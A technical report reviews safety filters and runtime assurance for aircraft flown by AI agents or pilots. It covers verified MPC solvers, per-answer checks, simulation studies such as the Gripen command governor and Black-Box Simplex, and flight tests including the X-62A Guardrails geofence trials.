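The European Space Agency funded a project that aimed to prove less, but about more realistic problems. In *Verification & Validation of Optimisation-Based Control Systems*, Lourenço, Costa and colleagues (2023) chose a gradient-type solver because it needs only simple operations such as multiplying a matrix by a vector. In theory, running ten times as many iterations makes the bound on the squared violation of the limits about a thousand times smaller. The bound never reaches zero, so a plan may still break a limit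 very slightly.

The requirements for the software came from the assumptions and intermediate results of the published convergence proof. Engineers reviewed the purely mathematical ones, such as whether the score is smooth. For most of the rest, they added assertions that the program checks as it runs. They attempted full proofs only for basic matrix operations, because proving everything was not realistic within the project.

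Checking the assertions revealed a mistake in the specification. Someone had swapped two variables in the definition of a set, so correct results from the solver failed the check. Another assertion required an expression to equal exactly 1 and failed because of rounding, although the formula was right. The team concluded that such checks need a small tolerance.

Their tests included a simulated spacecraft rendezvous with about 20 opportunities to fire the thrusters, three hours apart. The solver usually needed about 500 iterations, but once needed 2,000. Three hours is long enough for 2,000 iterations, but an aircraft filter would have to reserve time for that many at every step. The European Space Agency's *Verification and Validation of Real-Time Optimised Safety-Critical GNC SW Systems* (2024) lists later tests of the generated code on a space-grade processor.

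| Work | Solver | Example | What the tools checked | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Ellipsoid method | Helicopter landing, 16 variables | A safe, near-best plan in a fixed number of steps, in exact arithmetic | Rounding, analysed by hand |
| Davy and colleagues | Interior-point method for linear programs | 5 variables, 33 limits | The same, given the axioms | Rounding, linear equations, slope and curvature, several theorems |
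| Lourenço and colleagues | Gradient-type method | Spacecraft rendezvous | Requirements from the convergence proof, during test runs | Behaviour outside the tests |

### Checking each answer

A filter can also check every plan before using it and leave the solver unproved. For a quadratic program like the one above, four conditions show whether $z$ is the best answer:

$$Hz+A^{\mathsf T}\mu=-f,\qquad Az\le b,\qquad \mu\ge 0,\qquad \mu_i\,(A_iz-b_i)=0\ \text{ for every } i.$$

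The solver supplies a multiplier $\mu_i$ for each limit, which measures how strongly that limit pushes the answer away from the request. The last condition means that $\mu_i$ can be nonzero only if the plan is exactly at that limit. Wikner and colleagues use these conditions to decide when their solver has finished. If $H$ has only positive eigenvalues, an answer that meets all four conditions is the best one, however the solver found it.

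In the dive, the agent requested no upward acceleration and safety required at least 10 m/s², so the filter must minimise $\tfrac12u^2$ subject to $u\ge10$. The answer $u=10$ with $\mu=10$ meets every condition. An answer of 12 is safe but fails the last condition, because the plan does not touch the limit. An answer of 9 breaks the limit. Only the second condition, $Az\le b$, concerns safety. The others show whether the filter has interfered more than necessary.

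The safety check can therefore be simple:

1. Start from the measured state and run the planned inputs through the full nonlinear model.
2. Check that every input and predicted state is within the limits, and that the last state is in the terminal set.
3. If the plan passes before the deadline, send its first input and store the rest. Otherwise, send the next input from the last plan that passed.

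Checking a 40-step plan takes 40 steps of simulation and some comparisons, whereas the interior-point solver in *EIQP* may need to solve hundreds of systems of linear equations. The check also catches errors from the linear approximation, which a proof that the quadratic solver is correct would not cover. If the filter computes bounds on the aircraft's possible paths instead of simulating only one, the check can also allow for disturbances and for motion between time steps.

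Davy and colleagues reject certification after the fact as incompatible with online optimisation. Their objection is fair for a controller that has no fallback when an answer fails. A predictive safety filter can fall back on its stored plan, so rejecting an answer reduces the agent's freedom but does not by itself endanger the aircraft. The same is true if the solver wrongly reports that there is no solution.

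Because the filter changes the request as little as possible, its best plan often lies exactly on a limit, where a tiny rounding error would make it fail the check. The solver should therefore plan to slightly tighter limits than the check enforces, for example 3.99 g instead of 4 g. The check and the stored plan also need protected memory and reserved processor time, so that a fault in the solver cannot corrupt or delay them.

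Checking does not make the solver faster. A solver that is slow when many limits matter may fail to finish in time several times in a row during a single dangerous manoeuvre. Errors would then build up as the aircraft flew further along its stored plan. Designers can reduce this risk by storing a feedback rule with each plan, but they still need to know how long the solver can take in its hardest cases. I would require the strictest proof for the check and the fallback, and use timing analysis to show that the filter will seldom need the fallback.

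## What simulations have shown

A simulation tests the filter's rule, its code and a model of the aircraft together, while none of the proofs so far covers all three. Engineers can put a simulated aircraft in danger thousands of times at little cost. The simulation is much more useful if the simulated aircraft behaves differently from the model the filter uses to make predictions, because the test cannot reveal a prediction error if the two are identical.

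### Holding a fighter at its limits

A fighter pilot needs to fly right up to the limits on load factor and angle of attack while concentrating on the fight. In *Command Governor Approach to Maneuver Limiting in Fighter Aircraft*, Simon, Härkegård and Löfberg tested a command governor for this purpose in ARES, the simulator Saab uses to develop the Gripen fighter. ARES models the aerodynamics, structural loads, hydraulics, engine and sensors, and Saab relies on it up to the final clearance before flight. The researchers replaced some of the Gripen data with unclassified data so that they could publish. AI agents have since flown the E version of the Gripen.

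The limits were −3 to 9 g and −8 to 18 degrees of angle of attack. The flight controller already clipped the pilot's commands to these values, but the aircraft could still overshoot them. Engineers had tuned the controller at 25 combinations of speed and height to give the response

$$G(s)=\frac{\omega^2}{s^2+2\zeta\omega s+\omega^2},$$

where $\omega$ sets how fast the aircraft responds and $\zeta$ how strongly it damps oscillations. Away from those 25 points, the real response matched this formula less well.

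A classical governor relies on a precomputed set of all the combinations of aircraft state and constant command that respect the limits indefinitely. This set changes with the aircraft's dynamics, which depend on speed and height. Recomputing it in flight would take too much computing power. A single set that allowed for every change would keep the aircraft away from limits that a fighter has to reach, and switching between stored sets would void the guarantee. Simon and colleagues therefore replaced the set with a short prediction, as in MPC. Their governor predicts 40 steps of a sixtieth of a second ahead (0.67 seconds) and penalises predicted breaches without forbidding them. It has no terminal set, so it does not guarantee that the aircraft can stay within its limits beyond the horizon.

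They also simplified the plan. The command $i$ steps ahead is $\gamma^i\mu+\nu$, where $\nu$ is the value on which the command settles and $\mu$ is a temporary change that dies away because $\gamma$ is less than 1. The governor chooses these two numbers to minimise

$$\beta_1\mu^2+\beta_2(\nu-r)^2+\sum_{i=1}^{40}\big(s_{\alpha,i}^2+s_{n,i}^2\big),$$

where $r$ is the pilot's request and $s_{\alpha,i}$ and $s_{n,i}$ are the predicted breaches in angle of attack and load factor. With only two unknowns, the researchers expect a simple search to take microseconds. The weights needed care. Very small values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ gave a poor response, and values above 1 left the governor with no effect.

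The test was a maximum-rate turn in which the aircraft loses speed, so it reaches the load-factor limit first and the angle-of-attack limit later. Starting at Mach 0.75 and 1,000 metres, the governor reduced the load-factor overshoot from about 0.6 to 0.1 g and the angle-of-attack overshoot from 1.2 to 0.2 degrees. At Mach 0.4 it also reduced the overshoot, but it corrected so sharply that the angle of attack oscillated slightly. At one of the 25 tuned points, it barely needed to intervene.

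The governor acted only about 0.1 seconds before the overshoot, although it predicted much further ahead. Extending the prediction did not help, and adding a constant correction for the model's error helped very little. Simon and colleagues attribute this to errors in the predicted dynamics, such as the damping. For example, a governor that assumes a damping ratio of $\zeta=0.8$ predicts that a step from 1 to 9 g will overshoot by 0.12 g. If the true ratio is 0.6, the overshoot is 0.76 g. The load factor settles at 9 g in both cases, so no constant correction can describe the difference. The team could find this weakness only because ARES does not follow the governor's formula.

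### Three protections for a light aircraft

*Investigation of Practical Flight Envelope Protection Systems for Small Aircraft* (Falkena, Borst and Mulder, 2010) compared MPC with two simpler methods on a simulated Piper Seneca II, a twin-engined light aircraft. The goal was affordable protection for inexperienced pilots. A script requested a large pitch rate, which took the aircraft to its angle-of-attack limit, then to its pitch limit and, as it slowed, to its minimum speed. After 20 seconds the script reversed the request to test whether control returned promptly.

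The first method gave each limit its own PID controller, which responds to the present error, its sum over time and its rate of change. This controller took over the elevator once the aircraft reached the limit. The second, command limiting, reduced the request before it reached the flight controller. It allowed a pitch rate of at most

$$q\le\theta_{\max}-\theta,$$

so that an aircraft 5 degrees below its pitch limit could pitch up at no more than 5 degrees per second. With the wings level, this is the same as a control barrier function with a gain of 1 per second. The third method replaced the flight controller with MPC and added a technique called incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion, which uses measured accelerations to cancel most of the aircraft's own dynamics. The MPC could then predict with very simple equations.

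The PID controllers acted only after the aircraft had reached a limit, so they overshot slightly. Command limiting and MPC gave nearly identical results. The team then changed the simulated aircraft without adjusting the controllers, for example by increasing its mass by 10 per cent and its elevator effectiveness by 40 per cent. The PID controllers overshot further and oscillated, the response with command limiting changed a little at the start, and the response with MPC did not change. Falkena and colleagues still preferred command limiting, because MPC performed little better, required a faster computer and would be harder to certify.

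Their preference is reasonable for this test, but the test could reveal little of MPC's strengths. The aircraft reached its limits one at a time, in a single axis. Both methods also used the same formula to lower the pitch limit near the stall, so the MPC did not predict the loss of speed. In the descending turn at the start of this report, by contrast, a limiter that only cut the load factor would have let the aircraft descend through its floor. Part of MPC's robustness also comes from the inversion, which Falkena and colleagues did not test with either of the simpler methods. The inversion depends on measured accelerations, so it may be the most affected by sensor noise and delays. They left both for later work, along with turbulence.

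### Accepting a command only with a way out

An AI agent may request something that no pilot or test script would. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, describe a form of run-time assurance in which engineers need not verify either the main controller or the backup. At each step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
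2. The backup controller extends it into a sequence of commands that starts with the proposal.
3. A decision module simulates the sequence. It accepts the sequence only if the aircraft stays within its limits throughout, and would still do so if it repeated the last command for ever.
4. If the module accepts the sequence, it stores it in place of the old one. The aircraft then flies the next command in the stored sequence.

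If the first stored sequence is safe, every later one is too, because the module replaces a safe sequence only with another safe one. The argument is the same as for recursive feasibility. The module treats a late or missing sequence as rejected. It either passes a request unchanged or ignores it, whereas a predictive safety filter computes the safe command nearest to the request.

The backup controller can itself use MPC. In one test, MPC steered 12 simulated robots across a circle towards one another. The module rejected ten sequences, and the robots stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the minimum of 1.7.

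For the aircraft tests, Mehmood and colleagues simulated groups of F-16s, each modelled with 16 state variables. An autopilot sent them across a circle so that they would meet in the middle. The backup used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The networks advise turns for one pair of aircraft at a time, so in larger groups each aircraft followed the advice for the neighbour it most urgently needed to avoid. The module required a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near collision.

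| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The networks alone kept four aircraft safe but turned them much further off course than necessary. With 15, the aircraft flew a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

A sequence had to end with every aircraft banked at less than 15 degrees and every pair moving apart for several seconds. Two aircraft flying straight at constant speed will keep moving apart once they start to, because the square of the distance between them is a quadratic function of time that curves upwards. The final state therefore works like a terminal set, although it does not account for terrain or other traffic.

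The half-foot margin in the last test was possible because the module predicted with the same equations that moved the aircraft. Two F-16s flying head-on at the test speed of 807 feet per second would close half a foot in 0.3 milliseconds. To allow for prediction errors, the module would have to compute reachable sets. Mehmood and colleagues did this in about 2 milliseconds for seven robots with simple linear motion, but they describe it as intractable at present for large nonlinear systems. Even the plain simulation may be too slow for a large group. Their laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. Crossing the largest circle takes nearly two minutes. In the two seconds between decisions, the laptop could simulate 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, but only about seven seconds for 15 unless it simulated them in parallel.

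### Shielding a learning controller from the filter

A filter can cause a controller that keeps adapting in flight to adapt incorrectly. The September 2026 study *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* tested this on a simulated drone whose aerodynamics differed from the model in its controller. A script commanded turns, a climb and a speed increase. The limits were 30 degrees of bank and pitch, and there were also maximum rates of rotation.

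A conventional controller flew the drone. A neural network, trained over 130 million simulated steps, continually estimated how the drone differed from the model, and the controller used these estimates to correct its commands. A barrier-function filter then adjusted the control surfaces when necessary. The conventional controller alone followed the pitch commands poorly and exceeded the bank limit. The full system followed safe commands closely, and the filter intervened at about 35 and 65 seconds, when the scripted bank or pitch commands were too large.

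To see how the filter can mislead the network, let $e$ be the error between the requested and actual motion. In simplified form,

$$\dot e=-Ke+a+\Delta-v,$$

where $K$ is the conventional controller's gain, $a$ the learned correction, $\Delta$ the effect of the model's errors and $v$ the effect of the filter's change. The network's training rewards it for making $e$ match a reference error $m$, which fades as $\dot m=-Km$. Suppose the script requests 40 degrees of bank and the filter holds the drone at 30. The error of 10 degrees remains whatever the network does, so the network goes on increasing its estimates until they reach their preset bounds.

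The remedy is to include the filter's change in the reference, so that $\dot m=-Km-v$. Subtracting the two equations then gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(e-m)=-K(e-m)+a+\Delta.$$

The network no longer corrects for the filter's change, only for errors in the model. This would work equally well with a predictive safety filter, because the flight computer always has both the request and the filtered command. An agent whose network stays fixed in flight has no estimates that could drift this way.

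The study also shows how to reduce the filter's safety margins. The filter estimates the model's error from the measured rotation and reserves a margin only for what the estimate misses. In the long run, the missed part is at most the error's maximum rate of change divided by the estimator's gain, so a large but steady error requires only a small margin. The result assumes a known bound on that rate, and the published test covers a single flight.

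### MPC in training only

In *Constraint Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aeroelastic Aircraft*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kostelac (2025) uses MPC to train a learning agent, so that no optimisation solver has to run in flight. The agent moves a flap to steady a flexible wing in gusts. It issues 1,000 commands a second, which would leave very little time to solve an MPC problem with a long horizon. The simulation covers only a two-dimensional section of wing that can rise, fall and twist, so the results provide little evidence about a whole aircraft.

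During training, two MPC controllers plan for the best and worst plausible gusts and supply the lowest and highest safe flap commands. The agent picks a command between them and stores its choices in a table. The argument for safety is that lift and twisting force change in proportion to the flap's position, so a command between the two extremes leads to a state between their resulting states. If both of those states are within the limits, the one in between is too. The argument covers only two steps, or 2 milliseconds, and does not prove that the wing can stay within its limits afterwards.

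In flight, the controller averages the stored commands for the most similar states in the table. It first checks that the wing cannot end up too far from a stored, safe result:

$$(1+\Delta t\,L_x)\,\|x-x_j\|+\Delta t\,L_u\,\|u-u_j\|<d_j.$$

Here $x$ and $u$ are the present state and the averaged command, $x_j$ and $u_j$ are a stored pair, $\Delta t$ is the time step, and $d_j$ is the stored result's distance from the nearest limit. $L_x$ and $L_u$ measure how strongly the motion depends on the state and the command. The check is only as reliable as these two numbers, which Kostelac estimates by measuring the effect of small changes in the state and command. An estimate made at one point may be too low for another nearby.

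Kostelac ran 1,000 simulations with random gusts and a delay of 8 milliseconds in the flap's response. The average peak in angle of attack was 1.8 degrees with MPC and reinforcement learning combined, 2.3 with MPC alone and 2.4 with reinforcement learning alone. The combined method also reduced the peak vertical movement by about 9 per cent compared with MPC alone. The angle of attack settled in 0.83 seconds with MPC alone, 1.09 with the combined method and 4.42 with reinforcement learning alone.

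### Limits learned from flight data

All the filters described so far need engineers to state the limits. *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, a May 2026 paper from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, instead derives them from data. Antonakis and Kraïem recorded 362 seconds of aggressive flying in a simulator of an aerobatic aircraft, including stalls with angles of attack above 100 degrees, and trained a neural network on the recordings to predict the aircraft's motion. Its predictions become much less certain where the data are sparse or inconsistent, as they are after a stall. The protection treats a state as outside the envelope when the variance of the prediction exceeds ten times its typical value in the training data.

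The controller works much like MPC. Ten times a second, it predicts four seconds ahead and adjusts a planned series of corrections to keep the aircraft where the network is reliable. It adds the first correction to the pilot's aileron, elevator and rudder commands. To save time, it takes only one step toward the best plan at each update. It has no terminal set, and it penalizes leaving the envelope but does not forbid it.

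Antonakis and Kraïem tested the protection on four recordings of a human pilot's commands. It changed almost nothing in the gentlest one. In the other three, the pilot combined movements of all the controls to provoke a stall. The protection kept both the angle of attack and the sideslip below 15 degrees, whereas the angle of attack reached as much as 50 degrees without it.

This is an impressive result for a method that was given no information about where the stall occurs, but four recordings cannot show that it always works, and the researchers left a formal study of stability for later. Recorded commands also do not react to the protection, whereas a pilot or an AI agent might pull harder when the nose fails to rise. Defining the envelope from data carries a further risk. If a test team added many well-recorded spins, the network's predictions of spins might become less uncertain, and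 the protection might then allow them. Engineers would still have to specify which predictable states are dangerous and add limits such as a minimum height.

### Errors that the filter and the simulator share

| Study | Source of commands | Model used for prediction | Simulated aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues | Pilot inputs for a set turn | Simple ideal response | Saab's full development simulator |
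| Falkena and colleagues | Script | Very simple equations after inversion | Full nonlinear model, also with altered values |
| Mehmood and colleagues | Autopilot, with neural networks as backup | Full F-16 equations | The same equations |
| Drone study | Script, through a learning controller | Standard attitude equations with an error estimate | The same equations with altered aerodynamics |
| Kostelac | Learning agent | Linearised wing equations, mainly in training | The original nonlinear equations |
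| Antonakis and Kraïem | Recorded human pilot | Neural network | The richer simulator that supplied its training data |

Simon, Falkena, Antonakis and their colleagues tested protection on an aircraft model clearly more detailed than the one used for prediction. Kostelac also used two different models, but their predicted motions differ by less than 0.2 per cent. The F-16 tests are therefore good evidence that the acceptance rule works with unreliable controllers, but the Gripen tests are better evidence of how a filter performs when its model is imperfect.

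A more detailed simulator will not reveal a mistake that it shares with the filter's model. The ONERA network learned everything from the simulator in which it was later tested. If the simulated wing stalled at 18 degrees and the real one at 15, the network would learn the wrong value and still pass the test. The same could happen if engineers took the aerodynamic data for the filter and the simulator from one set of wind-tunnel measurements. More runs would not reveal the error. If a filter completes 1,000 random simulations without a breach, its chance of failing in another such simulation is below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That figure applies only to the simulated aircraft and to the kinds of gusts and commands the engineers chose.

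Engineers can test the filter better by making the simulated aircraft differ from the filter's model, as Falkena and colleagues did. In Autenrieb's simulation, similar changes caused the missile to exceed its limit. But changing the values doesn't test effects missing from both models, such as ice on the wing or a sensor delay.

Simulations are most convincing on questions that depend less on exact aerodynamics. They have shown that a learning controller can work against its filter, that a poorly chosen weight can make a governor useless, and that an acceptance rule can keep 15 aircraft apart when their controllers cannot. None of the six studies tested a predictive safety filter on a complete aircraft commanded by a trained AI agent, so the evidence for that combination comes only from tests of its parts.

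## What flight tests have shown

Flight tests can reveal errors in the filter's model that simulation misses if the simulator contains the same errors. They also expose the software to wind, delays and noisy sensors at once. However, test flights are expensive and few, so each result covers only a small part of the flight envelope.

### Predictive control on a jet trainer

In June 2004, an MPC guidance system steered a two-seat T-33 jet trainer over the Mojave desert. The aircraft was a Boeing testbed with an autopilot and parts of the avionics from the X-45 unmanned aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored the tests under its Software Enabled Control programme. *Flight Test of a Receding Horizon Controller for Autonomous UAV Guidance*, by Keviczky and Balas, describes the system. Receding horizon control is another common name for MPC. The software ran on a laptop and sent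 the autopilot commands for speed, turn rate and height. The T-33 had to follow a route that specified where it should be every half second.

The software updated its plan every half second and predicted 20 seconds ahead in 40 steps. It let each command change only once, at the start of the plan, so the solver found three numbers instead of 120. The solver ran separately from two tasks with strict deadlines, so a slow solution could not delay them.

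The prediction model had two parts. The first was a linear model of the aircraft and its autopilot that predicted speed, heading and climb angle. The team fitted it to Boeing's simulation. The second was a set of nonlinear equations that turned these predictions into a position. At each update, the software linearized the equations around the current speed, heading and climb angle, and used that approximation for the whole plan.

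This approximation is poor in a long turn. If the aircraft flies at 505 feet per second and turns at 2 degrees per second for 20 seconds, the linear equations place it about 800 feet too far forward and 140 feet too far to the side. Keviczky and Balas considered updating the approximation along the plan and found no significant improvement. That result is reasonable for following a route, because a new plan corrects the error half a second later. A safety filter relies on its plan ending in the terminal set, so an error of 800 feet there would be too large to ignore.

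Hard limits kept the commanded speed between 405 and 605 feet per second and the commanded turn rate at or below 2 degrees per second. At 505 feet per second, turning at the maximum rate takes only 29 degrees of bank and 1.14 g. The controller could also limit bank angle and vertical acceleration, but the team tested those limits only in simulation and left them out of the flight code. The flights are therefore good evidence that MPC can guide a jet in real time, but they provide very little evidence about whether it can protect a flight envelope.

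The limits that were not flight-tested were soft, and their penalty would also suit a safety filter. Many designs penalise the square of a breach, so a tiny breach adds almost no penalty. If an agent requests 5 g and the limit is 4 g, a filter that minimises $(5-u)^2+10\,(u-4)^2$ picks 4.09 g. Keviczky and Balas instead penalise a breach in proportion to its size. For load factors of 4 g or more, the filter would then minimise $(5-u)^2+10\,(u-4)$ and pick exactly 4 g, because just above the limit the penalty rises five times as fast as the squared term falls. With a large enough weight on the penalty, the solver breaks a limit only when no plan can respect all of them.

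Scheduling problems at the base left the team with only two flights to evaluate. The T-33 had no automatic throttle, so a pilot adjusted the speed by hand, guided by a light that signalled faster, slower or hold. As a result, the aircraft took an average of 50 to 100 seconds to respond to a speed command. The model did not include this delay, and the team had simulated only 5 to 10 seconds of extra delay. Each plan covered only 20 seconds, so it ended before the aircraft responded to a new speed command. There was also a wind of 25 to 30 knots.

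The T-33 still followed its route, though less closely than in simulation. A speed error of 15 feet per second lasting 100 seconds puts an aircraft 1,500 feet ahead of or behind its schedule, which a guidance system can usually tolerate. But the same delay could cause a safety filter to fail. If the filter planned to slow the aircraft by 10 per cent before turning away from a fence, but the aircraft did not slow, the turn would need 23 per cent more room at the same bank angle.

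During the flights, a ground operator could also announce a new threat, and the controller then switched to a route that avoided it. In simulation, the team changed the controller's model and limits after a fault. MPC makes such changes easy to program because the model and limits are inputs to the solver. A safety filter would also need a terminal set valid for the damaged aircraft.

In related flights by Schouwenaars, Valenti, Feron and How, a crew assigned tasks to an unmanned aircraft in spoken language. The planner always kept a safe loiter pattern available, the same precaution that kept Schouwenaars's simulated aircraft out of a dead end. This resembles an AI agent above an MPC layer because the crew chose the tasks and the planner had to find a safe way to fly them.

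### A drone that plans five seconds ahead

Computers have since become fast enough to solve a much larger problem on a small aircraft. In *3D Path-Following Guidance via Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for FW-sUAS* (2025), Hirst, Reale and Frew flew a 6.65-kilogram drone that researchers use to study severe weather. Ten times a second, the drone's computer planned five seconds ahead in 50 steps. Each step had a roll angle, a pitch angle and a throttle setting, so the solver had to find 150 numbers for each plan.

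The solver ran only one iteration on its plan per update, which keeps the computing time fairly constant but makes the plan less exact. The team chose the five-second horizon after timing the solver on the drone's hardware.

The commands went to an ordinary autopilot, and the model predicted how the autopilot would carry them out. For roll, it used

$$\dot\phi=K_\phi(\phi_c-\phi),$$

where $\phi_c$ is the commanded roll angle, $\phi$ the actual one, and $K_\phi$ about 2 per second. A filter between an AI agent and a flight controller needs the same kind of model, and engineers must fit it again whenever they change the flight controller.

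Hirst and colleagues collected 38 minutes of flight data, fitted the model to most of it and checked the model on the rest. The root-mean-square error, a kind of average, was 2.5 degrees in roll, 1.4 m/s in airspeed and 1.2 m/s² in the acceleration at right angles to the fuselage. If a pull-up fell short by 1.2 m/s² for 2.5 seconds, the aircraft would lose almost 4 metres more height than predicted. A robust filter needs a bound on the largest errors, which may be several times greater than these averages.

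The team flew two versions of the controller, one that targeted a constant ground speed and one that set its own speed. For comparison, they flew a standard method that steers towards a point further along the path and holds the airspeed at 21 metres per second. Each controller flew two laps of four curved paths in a breeze of 2 to 5 metres per second. The drone's tightest turn in still air, at its minimum speed of 20 metres per second and 45 degrees of bank, has a radius of 40.8 metres, so only the first path was gentle enough to follow exactly at that speed.

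| Path | Tightest radius (m) | Constant-speed MPC: mean and largest error (m) | Free-speed MPC: mean and largest error (m) | Standard method: mean and largest error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.7 | 1.4, 12.6 | 1.1, 12.9 | 4.6, 19.0 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 6.4, 37.6 | 7.0, 43.2 | 13.2, 62.0 |
| 3 | 30.2 | 3.0, 17.4 | 2.6, 29.1 | 8.5, 35.8 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 2.0, 15.8 | 2.3, 25.0 | 5.2, 35.6 |

Both MPC versions stayed closer to the path than the standard method, although they flew faster on average. They slowed down before tight turns, which the standard method could not do. For a safety filter, the largest error matters more than the mean. On the third path, the free-speed version's error averaged 2.6 metres but once reached 29 metres, which would have taken it through a fence 20 metres from the path.

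Hirst and colleagues' controller had hard limits on the commanded angles but soft limits on airspeed and angle of attack, with a penalty on the square of each breach. If their software measures angles in radians, as such programs usually do, exceeding the angle-of-attack limit by one degree is penalised about as much as being 1.7 metres off the path. Flying one metre per second too slow is penalised as much as being 100 metres off. The protection against a high angle of attack may therefore be much weaker than the protection against low speed. The model would not predict a stall, because its lift keeps rising in proportion to angle of attack. The summary of results lists the mean, median and highest airspeeds but not the lowest, which is the most relevant to a stall.

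The plans did not have to end in a terminal set, and the team acknowledges that the controller has no proof of recursive feasibility. They argue that the problem could lack a solution only if the airspeed fell to zero or the drone flew vertically, and that both are very unlikely. The argument works because the solver can break the soft limits when it has to, so a plan will exist but may not stay within those limits.

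The flights also showed that the model left out some of the ways the drone and its autopilot respond to sudden commands. The commands began to oscillate, and Hirst and colleagues reduced the oscillation by penalising rapid changes in roll, pitch and throttle. The same penalty would need care in a safety filter, because an escape may require rapid changes.

### A fighter inside a box of air

Guardrails, the barrier-function filter that Singletary and colleagues built for the X-62A, went through much harder tests of its limits. It does not use MPC, and a human pilot gave the commands. Between 9 and 20 September 2024, the jet completed 14 test points in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilot often tried to break the limits.

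The filter blends the pilot's request with a backup manoeuvre, and the backup's weight $\lambda$ rises towards one as the jet runs out of room to recover. Suppose the pilot pushes the stick forward near the floor, requesting 0.2 g, while the backup manoeuvre calls for 1.5 g. At $\lambda=0.8$, the filter commands 1.24 g and the nose rises. Holding level flight with the wings level requires a $\lambda$ of about 0.62. If the pilot pushes more gently and requests 0.8 g, about 0.29 is enough, so the jet levels out further above the floor. Singletary and colleagues found that the filter began to act relatively far from the floor. A predictive safety filter would pass both requests unchanged until following them would remove the jet's last way to recover.

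In the load-factor test, the pilot pulled hard enough to request much more than the upper limit of 4 g, which led to overshoots of fractions of a g. The researchers still report success on all 14 test points. Setting an acceptable overshoot before the flights would have made this result clearer. The researchers suggest capping the command slightly below the limit or giving the filter a more detailed model of how the jet responds.

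The height test began just under 21,000 feet, between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to descend through the floor, but the jet stayed between them. The weight $\lambda$ never reached one, so the pilot kept some control throughout. When the pilot turned away from the ceiling, $\lambda$ quickly fell to zero.

However, while the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, the jet bobbed gently up and down for about 50 seconds. As it sank, $\lambda$ rose and the backup manoeuvre lifted it, which lowered $\lambda$ and let the pilot's command push it down again. A steeper rise in $\lambda$ or a stronger backup manoeuvre would have reduced the motion, but the team wanted to leave the pilot more control. An AI agent that issues 50 commands a second could react to this motion much faster than a pilot and might make it worse.

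To enforce the geofence, the filter converted the jet's distance from the fence into the time left before the jet would cross it. The pilot flew straight at the fence, and the filter banked the jet until it was flying parallel to the fence. For the next 25 seconds, the pilot commanded hard rolls towards the fence. With $\lambda$ close to one, the filter allowed only small roll rates, and the jet stayed on the safe side.

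The team then tested the limits together. In one test, the pilot flew toward the fence with the nose about 5 degrees down, so that the jet would approach the fence and the floor at about the same time. The filter banked the jet to about 60 degrees and commanded between 1 and 3 g. A level turn at that bank needs 2 g, so the filter had enough load factor to raise the nose.

Adding the 4 g limit made the margin much smaller. The filter banked the jet to 75 degrees, where a level turn needs 3.86 g. At 200 metres per second, the remaining 0.14 g can raise the nose by only 0.1 degrees a second. A jet still descending at that bank would first have to roll towards level, which would weaken its turn away from the fence. An MPC filter would have to predict this conflict several seconds ahead.

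After the first turn, the pilot flew away from the fence, then turned hard back towards it with the nose down, and the filter intervened again. When the jet reached the floor, the pilot pulled hard, and the filter allowed the pull-up but capped it at 4 g. In another test, the pilot spent ten minutes repeatedly trying to exceed the limits. The jet never crossed the floor or the fence, but its load factor slightly exceeded the limit at times.

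These results are impressive for a filter whose model treats the jet as a point with zero angle of attack. The floor at 18,700 feet was more than 16,000 feet above the desert, so a breach would have harmed nobody. But the air at that height is about 56 per cent as dense as at sea level, which changes the lift available at a given speed and the engine's thrust. Engineers would have to test the model again at low altitude before relying on it to avoid the ground.

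The tests also left out some attitudes that a fighter agent might reach. The backup manoeuvre assumes that the jet is upright, with less than 90 degrees of bank. If an agent were free to fly inverted, its filter would need an escape manoeuvre that first rolls the jet upright. The filter passed all 14 tests, but 14 are too few to establish a low failure rate. A filter with a 19 per cent chance of failing each test would still pass all 14 about one time in 20.

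### AI agents in command

Before Guardrails flew on the X-62A, AI agents piloted the same jet through advanced fighter manoeuvres in 12 flight tests in December 2022, according to Air Force Materiel Command. An Air Force story from that year, republished by DefenceTalk, describes two protections. A safety pilot can switch the AI off at any time, and an automatic safety trip can disengage the jet's simulation system, the experimental part of its controls, when the jet leaves a set of safe conditions.

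A trip needs more room than a filter, because it stops the experimental software and leaves the recovery to the pilot. In the earlier dive, the aircraft was sinking at 50 metres per second and needed 62.5 metres for a full pull-up. If the pilot takes two seconds to react, the aircraft loses another 100 metres first, so the trip would have to act at least 162.5 metres above the floor. A trip is sensible for testing an agent, but it keeps the agent out of much of the envelope that a filter would allow.

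*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that an AI agent flew the X-62A through 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights in April 2026. The agent steered by live data from an infrared sensor. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) identifies the target aircraft as a T-38, a jet trainer. These flights are evidence that an agent can fly a fighter using real sensor data, but the number of intercepts does not show how close the jet came to its limits or whether a protection had to activate.

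A parallel programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS came closer to testing a safety filter for AI. It included the third-party agent and the limit-keeping rules that Kohler reports. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) adds that 3Laws Robotics, which Singletary co-founded and leads, supplied the software for those limits. The software may therefore be a successor to Guardrails, although neither account describes how it works.

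The two accounts also leave out the most important result: whether the agent was flying while the software enforced the limits, which limits it enforced, and how well the jet stayed within them. The agent and the safety software may have flown in separate tests, since InternetUA uses separate names, HAVE BALLDROP for the agent and HAVE DREIDEL for the software.

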